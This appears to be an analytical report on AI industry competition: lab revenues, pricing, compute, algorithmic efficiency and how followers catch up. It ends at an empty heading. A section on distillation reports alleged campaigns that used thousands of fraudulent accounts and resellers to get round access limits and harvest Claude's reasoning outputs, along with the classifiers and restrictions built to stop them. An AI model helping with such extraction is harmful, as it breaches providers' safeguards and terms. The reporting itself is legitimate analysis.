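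Shares of tokens overstate the commercial importance of cheap models. In the 2025 data that *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* cites, closed models cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens and open ones cost $0.23. (The paper says closed models cost around six times as much, but these prices give a ratio of about eight.) If those prices still applied, and the four labs charged the closed-model price while all others charged the open-model price, the four labs' 23% of tokens would bring in 71% of the revenue.

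OpenRouter's data also doesn't capture sales that labs make directly to large customers. The best figures for those come from Anthropic, which filed for a share offering in October 2026. American rules require an outside auditor to check the annual accounts in such a filing, though usually not the quarterly ones. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses and $131.7 billion cash* (2026), Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026.

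OpenAI has published no comparable accounts. Jin, in *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*, gives figures from documents for investors that the Wall Street Journal had seen. OpenAI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about them, according to CNA's *OpenAI posts steep losses even as quarterly revenue rises to $10 billion*. The two companies compare as follows, with OpenAI's second quarter worked out from the growth that Jin reports:

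| Revenue in 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI | Anthropic's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | about $6.7 billion | 63% |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | about $10 billion | 63% |

Both companies grew by about half in three months, so neither gained on the other. The comparison is rough, because they may count sales through cloud partners differently. It also leaves out Google, Meta and xAI, which sell AI as part of much larger businesses, so it doesn't show the two labs' share of the whole market. But $27 billion is a lot for customers to spend in one quarter if they could get much the same thing elsewhere for far less.

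Customers spending at least $100,000 a year brought in 74% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Eyes $40 Trillion Market as Revenue Surges Ahead of IPO* (2026). Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026) reports that Anthropic had more than 11,900 of these customers by the end of September, up from more than 950 a year earlier.

Some large customers evidently buy from more than one lab. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic's include every company in the Fortune 10, the ten American companies with the highest revenue. Alphabet, which owns Google and makes Gemini, has been in that group for years. (Alphabet also resells Claude through its cloud service, so this may not mean that its own staff prefer Claude.)

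The effective number of developers on OpenRouter can rise because users treat models as interchangeable or because they choose different models for different tasks. A company might send the same task to whichever model is cheapest that day, or it might send its coding to Claude and its translation to Gemini because the models differ. The 2.7-fold rise therefore doesn't show which practice is more common.

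### Would customers switch for a lower price?

Price data are a more direct test, but they are easy to misread. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, compared the prices of many models with how much they were used. Models priced 10% lower were used only 0.5% to 0.7% more. At that rate, a model at half the price would get only 3% to 5% more use. The study concludes that demand is not very sensitive to price and that closed models keep their pricing power for important work.

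However, the study compares different models, not the same model before and after a price change. Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost about 38 times as much per token as a small Qwen model and had far more users, because it was much better. Good models tend to be both expensive and popular, which can hide a strong effect of price. The result shows that people will pay for quality, but not whether they would pay extra for one of two equally good models.

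A survey in *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) asked paying users what they would do if their subscription became 25% more expensive. These are the answers of the 69 who paid for ChatGPT:

| Response to a 25% price rise | Share |
|---|---|
| Keep the current plan | 43.5% |
| Move to a cheaper plan | 21.7% |
| Switch to a competitor | 20.3% |
| Stop using AI tools | 14.5% |

More than half of these users would react to the higher price, so they are much more sensitive to price than the OpenRouter comparison suggests. But only 14 of the 69 would move to another company, whereas nearly all of them should if rival products were interchangeable and switching took no effort. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 12% to 31%, and people don't always do what they say they would. Only 18 paying Claude users answered, which is too few to support the paper's conclusion that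 price sensitivity is the same for every product.

Customers may also stay with a product because changing models can mean rewriting prompts, repeating tests and connecting the new model to their software. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* argues that these switching costs protect the American labs. In the 2025 data it cites, open models reached about 90% of the performance of closed ones, and moving suitable work to them would have been worth around $25 billion a year. Either the remaining performance gap mattered to customers or switching would have cost them too much. The later fall in the leading labs' share on OpenRouter suggests that many programmers do switch once the saving is large enough.

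Anthropic keeps its customers largely without long-term contracts. The company warned in its prospectus that many large clients had none and that two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. Yet Kahawatungu reports net revenue retention of about 900%, which means that the customers Anthropic had a year earlier, including any who have since left, were together spending about nine times as much. That is strong evidence against a mass departure, but it doesn't show loyalty to one lab, because these customers may have increased their spending on rivals just as quickly.

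Jin reports that OpenAI has cut the prices of its latest models to win market share, mainly from Anthropic's corporate customers, so it clearly believes that some business will move for a better price. Its GPT-6 Astra was already much cheaper per task in September than the equally rated Claude Fable 5.1. If customers had regarded the two models as interchangeable, many of Anthropic's would have had good reason to leave. Instead, Anthropic's run rate (its recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose by $10 billion in October, or 14%, to $81 billion, according to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic valued at $1.5 trillion as IPO raises record $81 billion*.

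On this evidence, customers do not treat the two leading labs as interchangeable. One month is a short time for a large company to change supplier, so OpenAI's lower prices may still have an effect. Prothom Alo attributes much of Anthropic's growth to its programming agent, Claude Code. If customers are staying for the software around the model, the models could be closer substitutes than the sales figures suggest.

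## How far do money and computing power decide who leads?

Money is more likely to get a lab near the front than into the lead. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are the only labs that have led the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and Epoch AI estimates that they also had the most computing power at the end of 2025. But the lab with the most computing power has often not had the best model, and Meta fell far behind in 2025 despite having plenty of computing power.

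### What 809 models show

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to separate the effect of computing power from that of better methods. They collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, along with each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. They also needed each model's training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that went into training it. They estimated this as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Then they fitted this equation:

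ln(score / (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(training compute) + period effect + developer effect + model effect

The left side is the score in logits, corrected for lucky guesses. Models are grouped into three release periods, and all models in the same period share a period effect, which captures methods that spread through the whole field. All of a company's models share a developer effect, and the model effect is whatever remains. Ten times as much compute adds 0.79 logits, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%.

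To turn a developer effect into a compute multiplier, we ask how much extra compute would have raised the score by the same amount:

multiplier = 10^(developer effect / 0.79)

DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 logits means that a small developer, the study's baseline, would have needed 2.3 times as much compute to get the same score. To match Microsoft, whose effect is 1.407 logits, the small developer would have needed about 60 times as much. These advantages can come from better data or engineering, or from using a stronger model as a teacher.

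Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the differences in score. Mertens and colleagues attribute 14 to 18% to the developer, and up to 34% when they compare only major developers' models of similar size. In the full sample, they attribute the remaining variation, nearly half, to differences between individual models. Within a single developer, a model at the 10th percentile of efficiency would have needed 41 times more compute to match one at the 90th percentile.

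At the frontier, the study attributes 80 to 90% of performance to compute, but this share depends on where one starts counting compute. The share is 77% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, the best model in the study's first period, and 88% for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, the best in its last. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if we count from about 10¹⁸ FLOP, the size of a tiny model. Counting from 10²² FLOP lowers them to about 52% and 81%.

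The change from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 doesn't have this problem. GPT-4.5 scored 2.5 logits higher. Extra compute contributed 2.9 logits, more than the whole improvement. Shared progress added 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while GPT-4.5's poor efficiency compared with other OpenAI models took away 1.3.

That is strong evidence about growth, but much weaker evidence about who leads. Compute at the frontier grew about 5,000-fold in the study's data, whereas rival labs at any one time differ by far smaller factors. By the study's formula, a lab with three times its rival's compute gains 0.38 logits, which would raise a score from 50% to 59%. The 41-fold spread between models of the same developer corresponds to 1.27 logits, about the difference between scores of 35% and 65%. Flagship models probably vary less than that, since the sample includes many small and specialised ones. Still,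 one disappointing training run could easily cancel out the gain from a threefold advantage in compute.

### Problems with the compute figures

Labs rarely disclose the training compute of closed models, so Mertens and colleagues used outside estimates for many of them. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about ten times Epoch AI's estimate of 3.8 × 10²⁶. With Epoch's figure in the same formula, extra compute explains 2.1 of the 2.5 logits rather than all of them, but it is still the largest factor.

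As their main check on this problem, Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without the doubtful closed models, which made DeepSeek-V3 the best model of the last period. Compute was still the largest contributor, at 1.5 logits. But the check has a worse problem, because it puts DeepSeek-V3's compute at about 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 19 times Epoch's figure. Counting all 671 billion of the model's parameters gives their figure, although the model uses only 37 billion of them for any one token. With Epoch's figure, compute contributes about 0.5 logits of an improvement of 1.8. (The paper's table gives the improvement as 2.5, which doesn't match the scores beside it.) A full recalculation would also change the formula slightly, but this check can't support the claim that compute dominates.

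The study's estimates of the leading labs' own efficiency are also imprecise. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI apparently had no more than three usable models each. OpenAI's estimated multiplier is about 10, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.2 to more than 500. The data can't show whether any of these labs had better methods than the others.

MMLU-Pro was nearly saturated by the end of the study period, with GPT-4.5 at 85%. The study leaves out reasoning models, which have led the ECI since September 2024, because their scores depend partly on how much compute they use while answering. When Mertens and colleagues added ten of them, they found that frontier progress depended less on scale, although scale was still the largest factor.

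### Higher scores from smaller training runs

Several releases in 2025 contradict the idea that the largest training run produces the best model. These are Epoch AI's estimates, with ECI scores from its late-May 2026 edition:

| Model | Lab | Announced in 2025 | Training compute (10²⁶ FLOP) | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | 17 February | 3.5 | 139.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 24 February | 0.33 | 142.0 |
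| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | 27 February | 3.8 | 137.7 |
| Grok 4 | xAI | 9 July | 5.0 | 147.4 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 7 August | 0.66 | 150.0 |

Grok 4 used about 7.6 times as much training compute as GPT-5 but scored 2.6 points lower. Epoch labels both compute figures speculative, but even if each were wrong by a factor of two in the direction that narrows the gap, Grok 4 would still have used nearly twice as much. The intervals of the two scores overlap, so GPT-5 may not have been the better model. But if training compute decided which model was better, Grok 4 should have been clearly ahead.

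The February releases point the same way. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored higher than two models with roughly ten times its compute that came out within a week of it. Its compute estimate rests on Anthropic's comment that training cost a few tens of millions of dollars, and even the top of Epoch AI's range is less than a third of Grok 3's figure. (Earlier Claude models can't serve as a test, because Epoch worked out their compute from their benchmark scores.)

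Reasoning explains much of the February result, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet could reason at length before answering and GPT-4.5 could not. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) estimates that the new training methods for reasoning let a lab reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pre-training, the long first stage of training on text. OpenAI applied those methods to a smaller model because it didn't have the time, experiments or data to do so at GPT-4.5's scale. But reasoning doesn't explain why GPT-5 matched Grok 4, because both were reasoning models.

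### Training, experiments and serving users

Training compute covers only the final training run. A lab also needs computing power for the experiments it uses to plan that run, and for serving its users. Epoch AI thinks that, including experiments, OpenAI probably used more compute to develop GPT-5 than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to $9 billion in 2025. OpenAI also had almost three times xAI's total computing power at the end of 2025. GPT-5 is therefore good evidence against the importance of one huge training run, but weak evidence against the importance of compute in general. OpenAI may have found better methods partly because it could run more experiments.

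These uses compete for the same chips. In Transformer's 2025 article *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI said that a training run of 10²⁷ FLOP would have taken up around half of OpenAI's chips for three months, which he called "pretty irresponsible". By the end of that year, the same run would have needed only about a seventh of the company's chips.

Labs divide their compute differently. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its compute to serve users and half for research, including training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that $2.38 billion of this, or 27%, went to serving paying customers and at least $5.93 billion to training, research and Anthropic's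 own use of Claude. The share for serving paying customers was 44% a year earlier.

Anthropic rose to the top of the ECI in June 2026, a year in which OpenAI planned to spend about $50 billion on compute. Even if only a third of that fell in the first half of the year, OpenAI's bill for those months was nearly twice Anthropic's. But if OpenAI still used half of its compute to serve users, it had about $8 billion left for research and training, only around 40% more than Anthropic. Anthropic's lead shows that a lab can overcome a disadvantage of that size, but not whether it could overtake a rival spending five or ten times as much.

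### Meta, and whether compute is necessary

Epoch AI measures total computing power in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would have the same capacity. The next table sets its estimates beside each lab's distance from the leader on the ECI:

| Lab | Compute, end of 2025 (thousand H100-equivalents, 90% interval) | Points behind, end of 2025 | Points behind, 1 September 2026 |
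|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 (1,251–2,185) | 0 | 0.8 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 (1,008–2,549) | 2.0 | 5.4 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 (842–1,717) | 5.1 | 0 |
| Meta | 996 (606–1,638) | 22.0 | 7.3 |
| xAI | 615 (551–700) | 8.2 | 6.3 |

At the end of 2025, the labs ranked in the same order by compute and by capability, except that Meta had more compute than xAI but was far behind it in capability. Eight months later, Anthropic had moved from third to first. Five labs are too few for a reliable correlation, and most of the intervals overlap.

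Meta had even more chips than the table suggests. The company as a whole owned about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, more than OpenAI used, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). But in mid-2025 around half of its capacity ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements on its social networks. Meta also trained its disappointing Llama 4 Maverick with only 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a seventeenth of what it had used for Llama 3.1-405B the year before. It announced the much larger Llama 4 Behemoth at the same time without releasing it, and that model did not clearly beat rival labs' best models either. So Meta is a good example of a rich company that failed to lead, but Maverick's training run was too small to count as a big one that failed.

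Meta then spent heavily to catch up. It offered top researchers enormous pay, gave its new AI division a larger share of the company's chips and rented more from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. It closed most of the gap with Muse Spark in April 2026. Because Meta changed its staff and its computing power at about the same time, we can't tell which helped more.

The evidence fits the view that a lab needs a great deal of compute to lead, but that compute alone isn't enough. No developer outside the five in the table has led the ECI, and Epoch thinks these five probably have the most compute. It is less clear how much a lab needs. Anthropic led the index in the summer of 2024, and at the end of that year it had about 209,000 H100-equivalents while OpenAI had about 386,000. This means a lab has led at least once with about half as much compute as the richest lab.

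Even the rough match between compute and rank may overstate the effect of compute, because labs with successful models also earn more money to spend on it. Anthropic's revenue run rate rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and in April it signed large new deals with Amazon and Google. It has some of its current computing power because its earlier models were good.

### Who owns the chips?

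Capital for AI is highly concentrated. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the planned capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta for 2026. The total was at least $640 billion in January and $720–740 billion by October:

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 (October) |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
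| Meta | $135–145 billion |

Most of this money pays for data centres and their chips, but much of the capacity goes to other companies. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and around half of that served its cloud business. Epoch AI therefore can't say whether Google DeepMind had more computing power than OpenAI. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

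The largest data centres often serve a lab that doesn't own them. Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) treats Anthropic as its only or main user. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, had about 550,000 in its two Colossus data centres in Memphis. In 2026 it agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic. By October its agreements with Anthropic were worth up to $120.5 billion through 2029, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

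xAI had carried out the largest training run known to the public and never led the ECI, and now its parent company rents chips to the lab that overtook everyone. Perhaps SpaceX simply valued the rent more than what xAI could do with the chips. Either way, a shortage of compute can't have been xAI's main problem.

Google is in a similar position. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* explains that Amazon and Google both invest in Anthropic, sell it computing power, resell Claude and compete with it. A company that earns money from a rival lab's success has less reason to keep its chips for its own models. Capital can therefore reach whichever lab has paying customers, which makes it harder for any one owner to turn its chips into a lasting lead. The arrangement also makes Anthropic dependent on competitors. To reduce that dependence, it has begun leasing equipment for sites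 where outside partners will supply the buildings and power.

Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at up to $567 billion, while MarketWatch estimates $807 billion. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* notes that the prospectus redacts one aggregate figure and that MarketWatch's estimate mixes firm commitments with possible spending. The firmest figure is the minimum of $276.2 billion that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses the capacity. The money is due only as they deliver that capacity, according to Sean (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*.

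### Who can afford the next step?

The largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year since 2020, and Grok 4's cost around $500 million. At the same price per operation, a run five times as large would cost $2.5 billion. All five leading labs could pay for that. Anthropic spent more than twice that on training, research and internal use in six months. Another fivefold increase would bring the cost to $12.5 billion, roughly what Anthropic's research and training compute costs in a year at its early-2026 rate. Cheaper chips would lower both figures, but a lab would still have to give up many experiments to do the larger run.

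OpenAI and Anthropic depend on fast-growing revenue and on investors. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five biggest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the capacity arrives. That is more than twice Anthropic's annualized revenue in spring 2026 and about a quarter more than the October figure of $81 billion. If revenue stopped growing, Anthropic could not pay for these contracts out of its sales.

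Google and Meta can draw on their parent companies' other businesses, but that money is limited too. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45.2 billion more than their businesses brought in, whereas a year earlier they had a positive free cash flow of $36.4 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays these figures from the Financial Times, also reports that SpaceX plans to spend $278 billion on its Colossus data centres in 2027. That is more than any of the four big companies planned to spend in 2026, so xAI may soon have far more compute than its rank in the table suggests, unless SpaceX rents most of it out.

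Even a lab with enough money has to wait for computing power. Anthropic says it buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that its customers want more than it can supply. In its prospectus, it warns of chip shortages and delays in connecting data centres to the power grid. Three manufacturers, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make almost all of the special fast memory that AI chips need. In October Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

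For now, a lab can increase its computing power faster than the supply of chips grows by outbidding other users. The five leading labs together used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and their demand helped push up the price of renting chips by about 30% in early 2026. Epoch AI illustrates how long this could last with a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with a combined 20% of the world's AI computing power and quadruple their own every year while the total triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and about 80% after five. After that, neither could grow much faster than chip production without taking share from the other.

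## How do developers with less computing power catch up?

Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, which it released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used eleven times as much for GPT-5. Yet Kimi K2.5 scored only 1.8 points lower on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), less than six months after GPT-5 came out. Two other pairs of models show much the same thing in Epoch's late-May data:

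| Earlier model (training compute, ECI) | Later model (training compute, ECI) | Time between | Compute ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (3.3 × 10²⁵, 142.0) | DeepSeek-R1, May 2025 version (4.0 × 10²⁴, 142.2) | 3 months | 8 |
| Grok 4 (5.0 × 10²⁶, 147.4) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (4.2 × 10²⁴, 146.5) | 5 months | 119 |
| GPT-5 (6.6 × 10²⁵, 150.0) | Kimi K2.5 (5.8 × 10²⁴, 148.2) | 6 months | 11 |

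These pairs favor the followers because Grok 4 was inefficient. Epoch's compute figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 are also speculative. It is more confident in its figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1, and in that pair the follower still needed only an eighth of the other model's compute.

Methods may have improved between the two releases. The follower may also have had better methods of its own, or trained its model on a rival model's answers.

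### How fast do methods improve?

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a developer gets from a given amount of training compute. Researchers usually measure its growth by how much the compute needed to reach the same capability falls each year. If it falls sixfold a year, a capability that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today will require about 1.7 × 10²⁵ in a year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ in two.

The sixfold figure is the central estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. It assumes that

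capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

Here k is the gain from more compute, and b is the quality of the methods. The paper estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models within a family differ in compute but share a training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, which implies about a 6-fold improvement each year (e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6). But the three families gave quite different values of k, so the plausible range runs from no improvement to 50-fold a year.

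Other estimates differ partly because they measure something else. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) tries to explain an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold gain in ten years. Mertens and colleagues, whose 809 models cover 29 months, give one figure for methods that spread through the whole field and a much larger one for reaching modest scores. Converted to yearly rates, the estimates compare as follows:

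| Source | What it measures | Fall in required compute per year |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues | Progress shared by all developers | 2.3-fold |
| Earlier estimate in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Average over ten years | 2.7-fold |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Most capable models at each date | 6-fold (1 to 50) |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Models with the best methods at each date | 9-fold (3 to 40) |
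| Mertens and colleagues | Reaching a modest score | up to 41-fold |

Reproducing an old result with less compute is a different problem from improving the best model, because a developer that only wants to match an old score can use everything learned since, including a stronger model as a teacher. The 41-fold figure therefore combines shared progress with the advantages of particular developers and models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* excludes distilled models, which are trained on another model's outputs, because their own training compute doesn't include the compute used to train the teacher.

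The sixfold rate explains only part of Kimi K2.5's result. Over the 173 days after GPT-5's release, it would cut the required compute by a factor of 2.3. Kimi K2.5 also scored slightly lower than GPT-5. The paper's k implies that a tenfold increase in compute adds roughly 9 points on the ECI, so Moonshot would have needed about 1.6 times the compute it used to match GPT-5 exactly. That is a seventh of OpenAI's compute. Better methods over time explain a factor of 2.3 of this sevenfold gap, leaving a factor of about three. If Epoch has overestimated GPT-5's compute threefold, that explains the rest. Otherwise Moonshot had some further advantage.

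### Why better methods help the leader too

Fast progress in methods need not close the gap, even though it makes old capabilities cheap. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) explain why in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. They consider everything that lets a developer get more from its money, including cheaper chips and better algorithms. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet benchmark cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021.

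Such improvements have two effects. The access effect is that a given capability becomes cheaper, so more developers can afford it. The performance effect is that a given budget, including the leader's, buys more capability. So when a follower can afford last year's best model, the leader can use the same methods to build a better one. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) had already described both effects for improvements in the use of data.

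Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute, and both have the same methods. With the equation above, the leader is about 9 ECI points ahead whatever the value of b, because b is the same for both. Faster progress in methods only changes how long the follower takes to reach the leader's present level:

| Yearly efficiency gain for both | Score gap | Follower's lag, with constant compute |
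|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 9 points | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 9 points | 15 months |
| 20-fold | 9 points | 9 months |

The lag can therefore shorten while the score gap stays the same. If both developers also make their training runs five times larger every year, the lag at the sixfold rate falls from 15 months to eight, but the gap is still 9 points. However, the gap depends on k, and the values from the three Llama families give gaps of about 7 to 11 points.

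Leaders can even gain more than followers from the same discovery. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* examines the change from LSTMs, an older kind of neural network, to transformers, which most language models use today. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, this change alone made training 352 times more efficient, and all the improvements studied made it about 3,360 times more efficient. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, ten years of progress might have made it only 20 times more efficient. In the equation, transformers increased both k and b, so they most helped the developers with the most compute.

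Pilz and colleagues make an important exception for tasks with a performance ceiling, where followers catch up because the leader can no longer improve. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds little. The leader can also pull further ahead by spending more. Training GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million in 2020, whereas GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

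### How methods spread

The example of two developers with the same methods is a simplification, because a lab that discovers a method has it before others do and may keep it secret. Mertens and colleagues conclude that a meaningful part of efficiency gains is proprietary, so methods may spread more slowly than people often assume.

Publication used to be the easiest way to learn a rival's methods. In 2019 OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms, but its GPT-4 report in 2023 contained almost none of this. Pilz and colleagues think improvements in efficiency now spread mainly when employees change companies. A researcher who moves can bring knowledge of what worked and, perhaps just as usefully, what failed. Moonshot's founder, for instance, used to work at Google and Meta, according to Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them*. Nobody has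 measured how much such moves add to a later model's capability.

Open-weight releases let a developer skip much of the work. It can take a model that someone else has paid to train, study its design and continue training it for its own purposes. Releasing open weights also helps Chinese labs that don't have enough chips to serve users. When Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, Moonshot's own service was very slow, but companies abroad could run the model on their own hardware. Mint describes this as a way round the chip restrictions. Pilz and colleagues also mention that a competitor or government could steal a closed model's parameters.

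A follower also saves money because the leader has already shown what is possible and which direction is worth pursuing. scaling01 lists this among the likely reasons Chinese models have progressed quickly. The saving doesn't appear in estimates of training compute, but it could be large, given how much the leading labs spend on experiments.

### What distillation involves

To distill a model, a developer sends it a large number of questions and trains another model on the answers. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. Academic researchers do it too, and Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* cites a prominent early study of reasoning that used Google's Gemini. The dispute is about developers that distill a competitor's model without permission.

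The most useful data are transcripts of the stronger model's reasoning, because they show how it reached an answer. A developer can also have the stronger model write practice tasks. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores, the stronger model can grade the weaker model's attempts, so the developer doesn't need to copy any answers.

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese labs of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude. The numbers of exchanges differed greatly:

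| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | Main targets, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | more than 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | more than 3.4 million | Reasoning, tool use, coding, computer vision |
| MiniMax | more than 13 million | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, so the labs allegedly used resellers that spread requests across thousands of accounts. Anthropic says it identified the labs from network addresses, payment patterns and account data that matched particular employees. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

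Anthropic later wrote to two senators, attributing another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June to Alibaba, Tom's Hardware reported. By September it had counted close to 200 million suspicious exchanges. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published that month, says that one distillation case involved a model from Anthropic's strongest classes, Fable or Mythos. OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access limits to harvest answers, according to Just Security. OpenAI later linked another attempt to people associated with Moonshot.

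DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had not responded publicly when TechInformed covered the February accusations. In July Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper that Kimi K3's gains came from changes to the model's architecture, not from distillation. This denial covers only K3's gains, and Moonshot could have distilled Claude even if distillation was not the main reason for K3's performance.

Outsiders can't check most of Anthropic's evidence, and Anthropic has a stake in the matter because it competes with these labs and supports export controls against China. Separately, Reuters journalists examined more than 300 Chinese research papers, patents, company documents and job advertisements and concluded that Chinese models were learning from the answers of ChatGPT and other American models, according to GSMinfo's *Обмеження США та захист OpenAI і Anthropic загальмували розробку ШІ-моделей у Китаї*.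 Chinese developers therefore very likely use distillation, but how much it helps them is far less certain.

### How much does distillation contribute?

Anthropic claims that the Chinese labs' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its February post includes no test of this claim. The number of exchanges is a poor guide to how much the labs gained. Assuming an average of 5,000 tokens each, Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges came to 17 billion tokens, very little compared with the trillions used in pre-training. But developers use such data mainly in post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to do particular tasks well, where a small amount of good data can make a large difference.

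Post-training can raise scores without much extra compute. Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 have the same estimated training compute, but GLM-4.7, released twelve weeks later, scored 3.2 ECI points higher. The size of the gain is uncertain because GLM-4.6's score has a wide margin of error, and the scores don't show whether Z.ai trained on answers from another company's model.

For Kimi K2.5, the unexplained factor of three in compute corresponds to about 4.5 ECI points. If distillation explained the whole factor, it would have moved Moonshot forward by about four months at the frontier's recent pace. That is plausible because Moonshot's alleged campaign targeted skills the model needed, but Anthropic did not say which Moonshot model used the data. Better engineering or training aimed at public benchmarks could also explain it.

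scaling01 looked for the effect of distillation in the timing of China's progress. On the Artificial Analysis index, Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones since some time between August and October 2025, although they have less compute. This isn't just because the American labs were closer to the top of the scale, since the difference remained after a correction for that. But scaling01 doesn't consider it good evidence of distillation. The index contains tasks that are easy to train for, and the comparison used the two fastest-growing Chinese labs, so their progress may be partly luck.

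### Defences against distillation in autumn 2026

A better test would be whether Chinese labs slow down when distillation becomes harder. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested from Claude by 90 to 99%. The company restricts how reasoning data moves between accounts, uses a classifier to block attempts to extract it and charges persistent offenders for blocked requests. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, Anthropic says it gave up significant revenue by turning this traffic away.

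Anthropic can't count the exchanges it fails to detect, so the true reduction may be smaller. It also named Z.ai as a company that had tried to distill Claude while developing GLM-5.3. Z.ai did not immediately respond, according to The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*.

Six weeks later, Reuters reported that Z.ai had fallen behind schedule. In the report, which The Business Times carried as *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, two unnamed people said Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November. One of them blamed the delay partly on better defences against distillation. Another source said the defences had also slowed Moonshot, and that it had begun distilling models from Google and Meta instead.

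If these accounts are right, distillation mattered to both labs, and blocking it at two American companies caused some delay. But the accounts come from a few anonymous people, and GLM-5.5 was at most a few weeks late when they spoke. Labs often miss internal deadlines for ordinary reasons, and a model with about 3 trillion parameters, four times as many as GLM-5.4, is hard to train anyway. The move to Google's and Meta's models suggests that defences at only some labs will have a limited effect.

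### Export controls and rented chips

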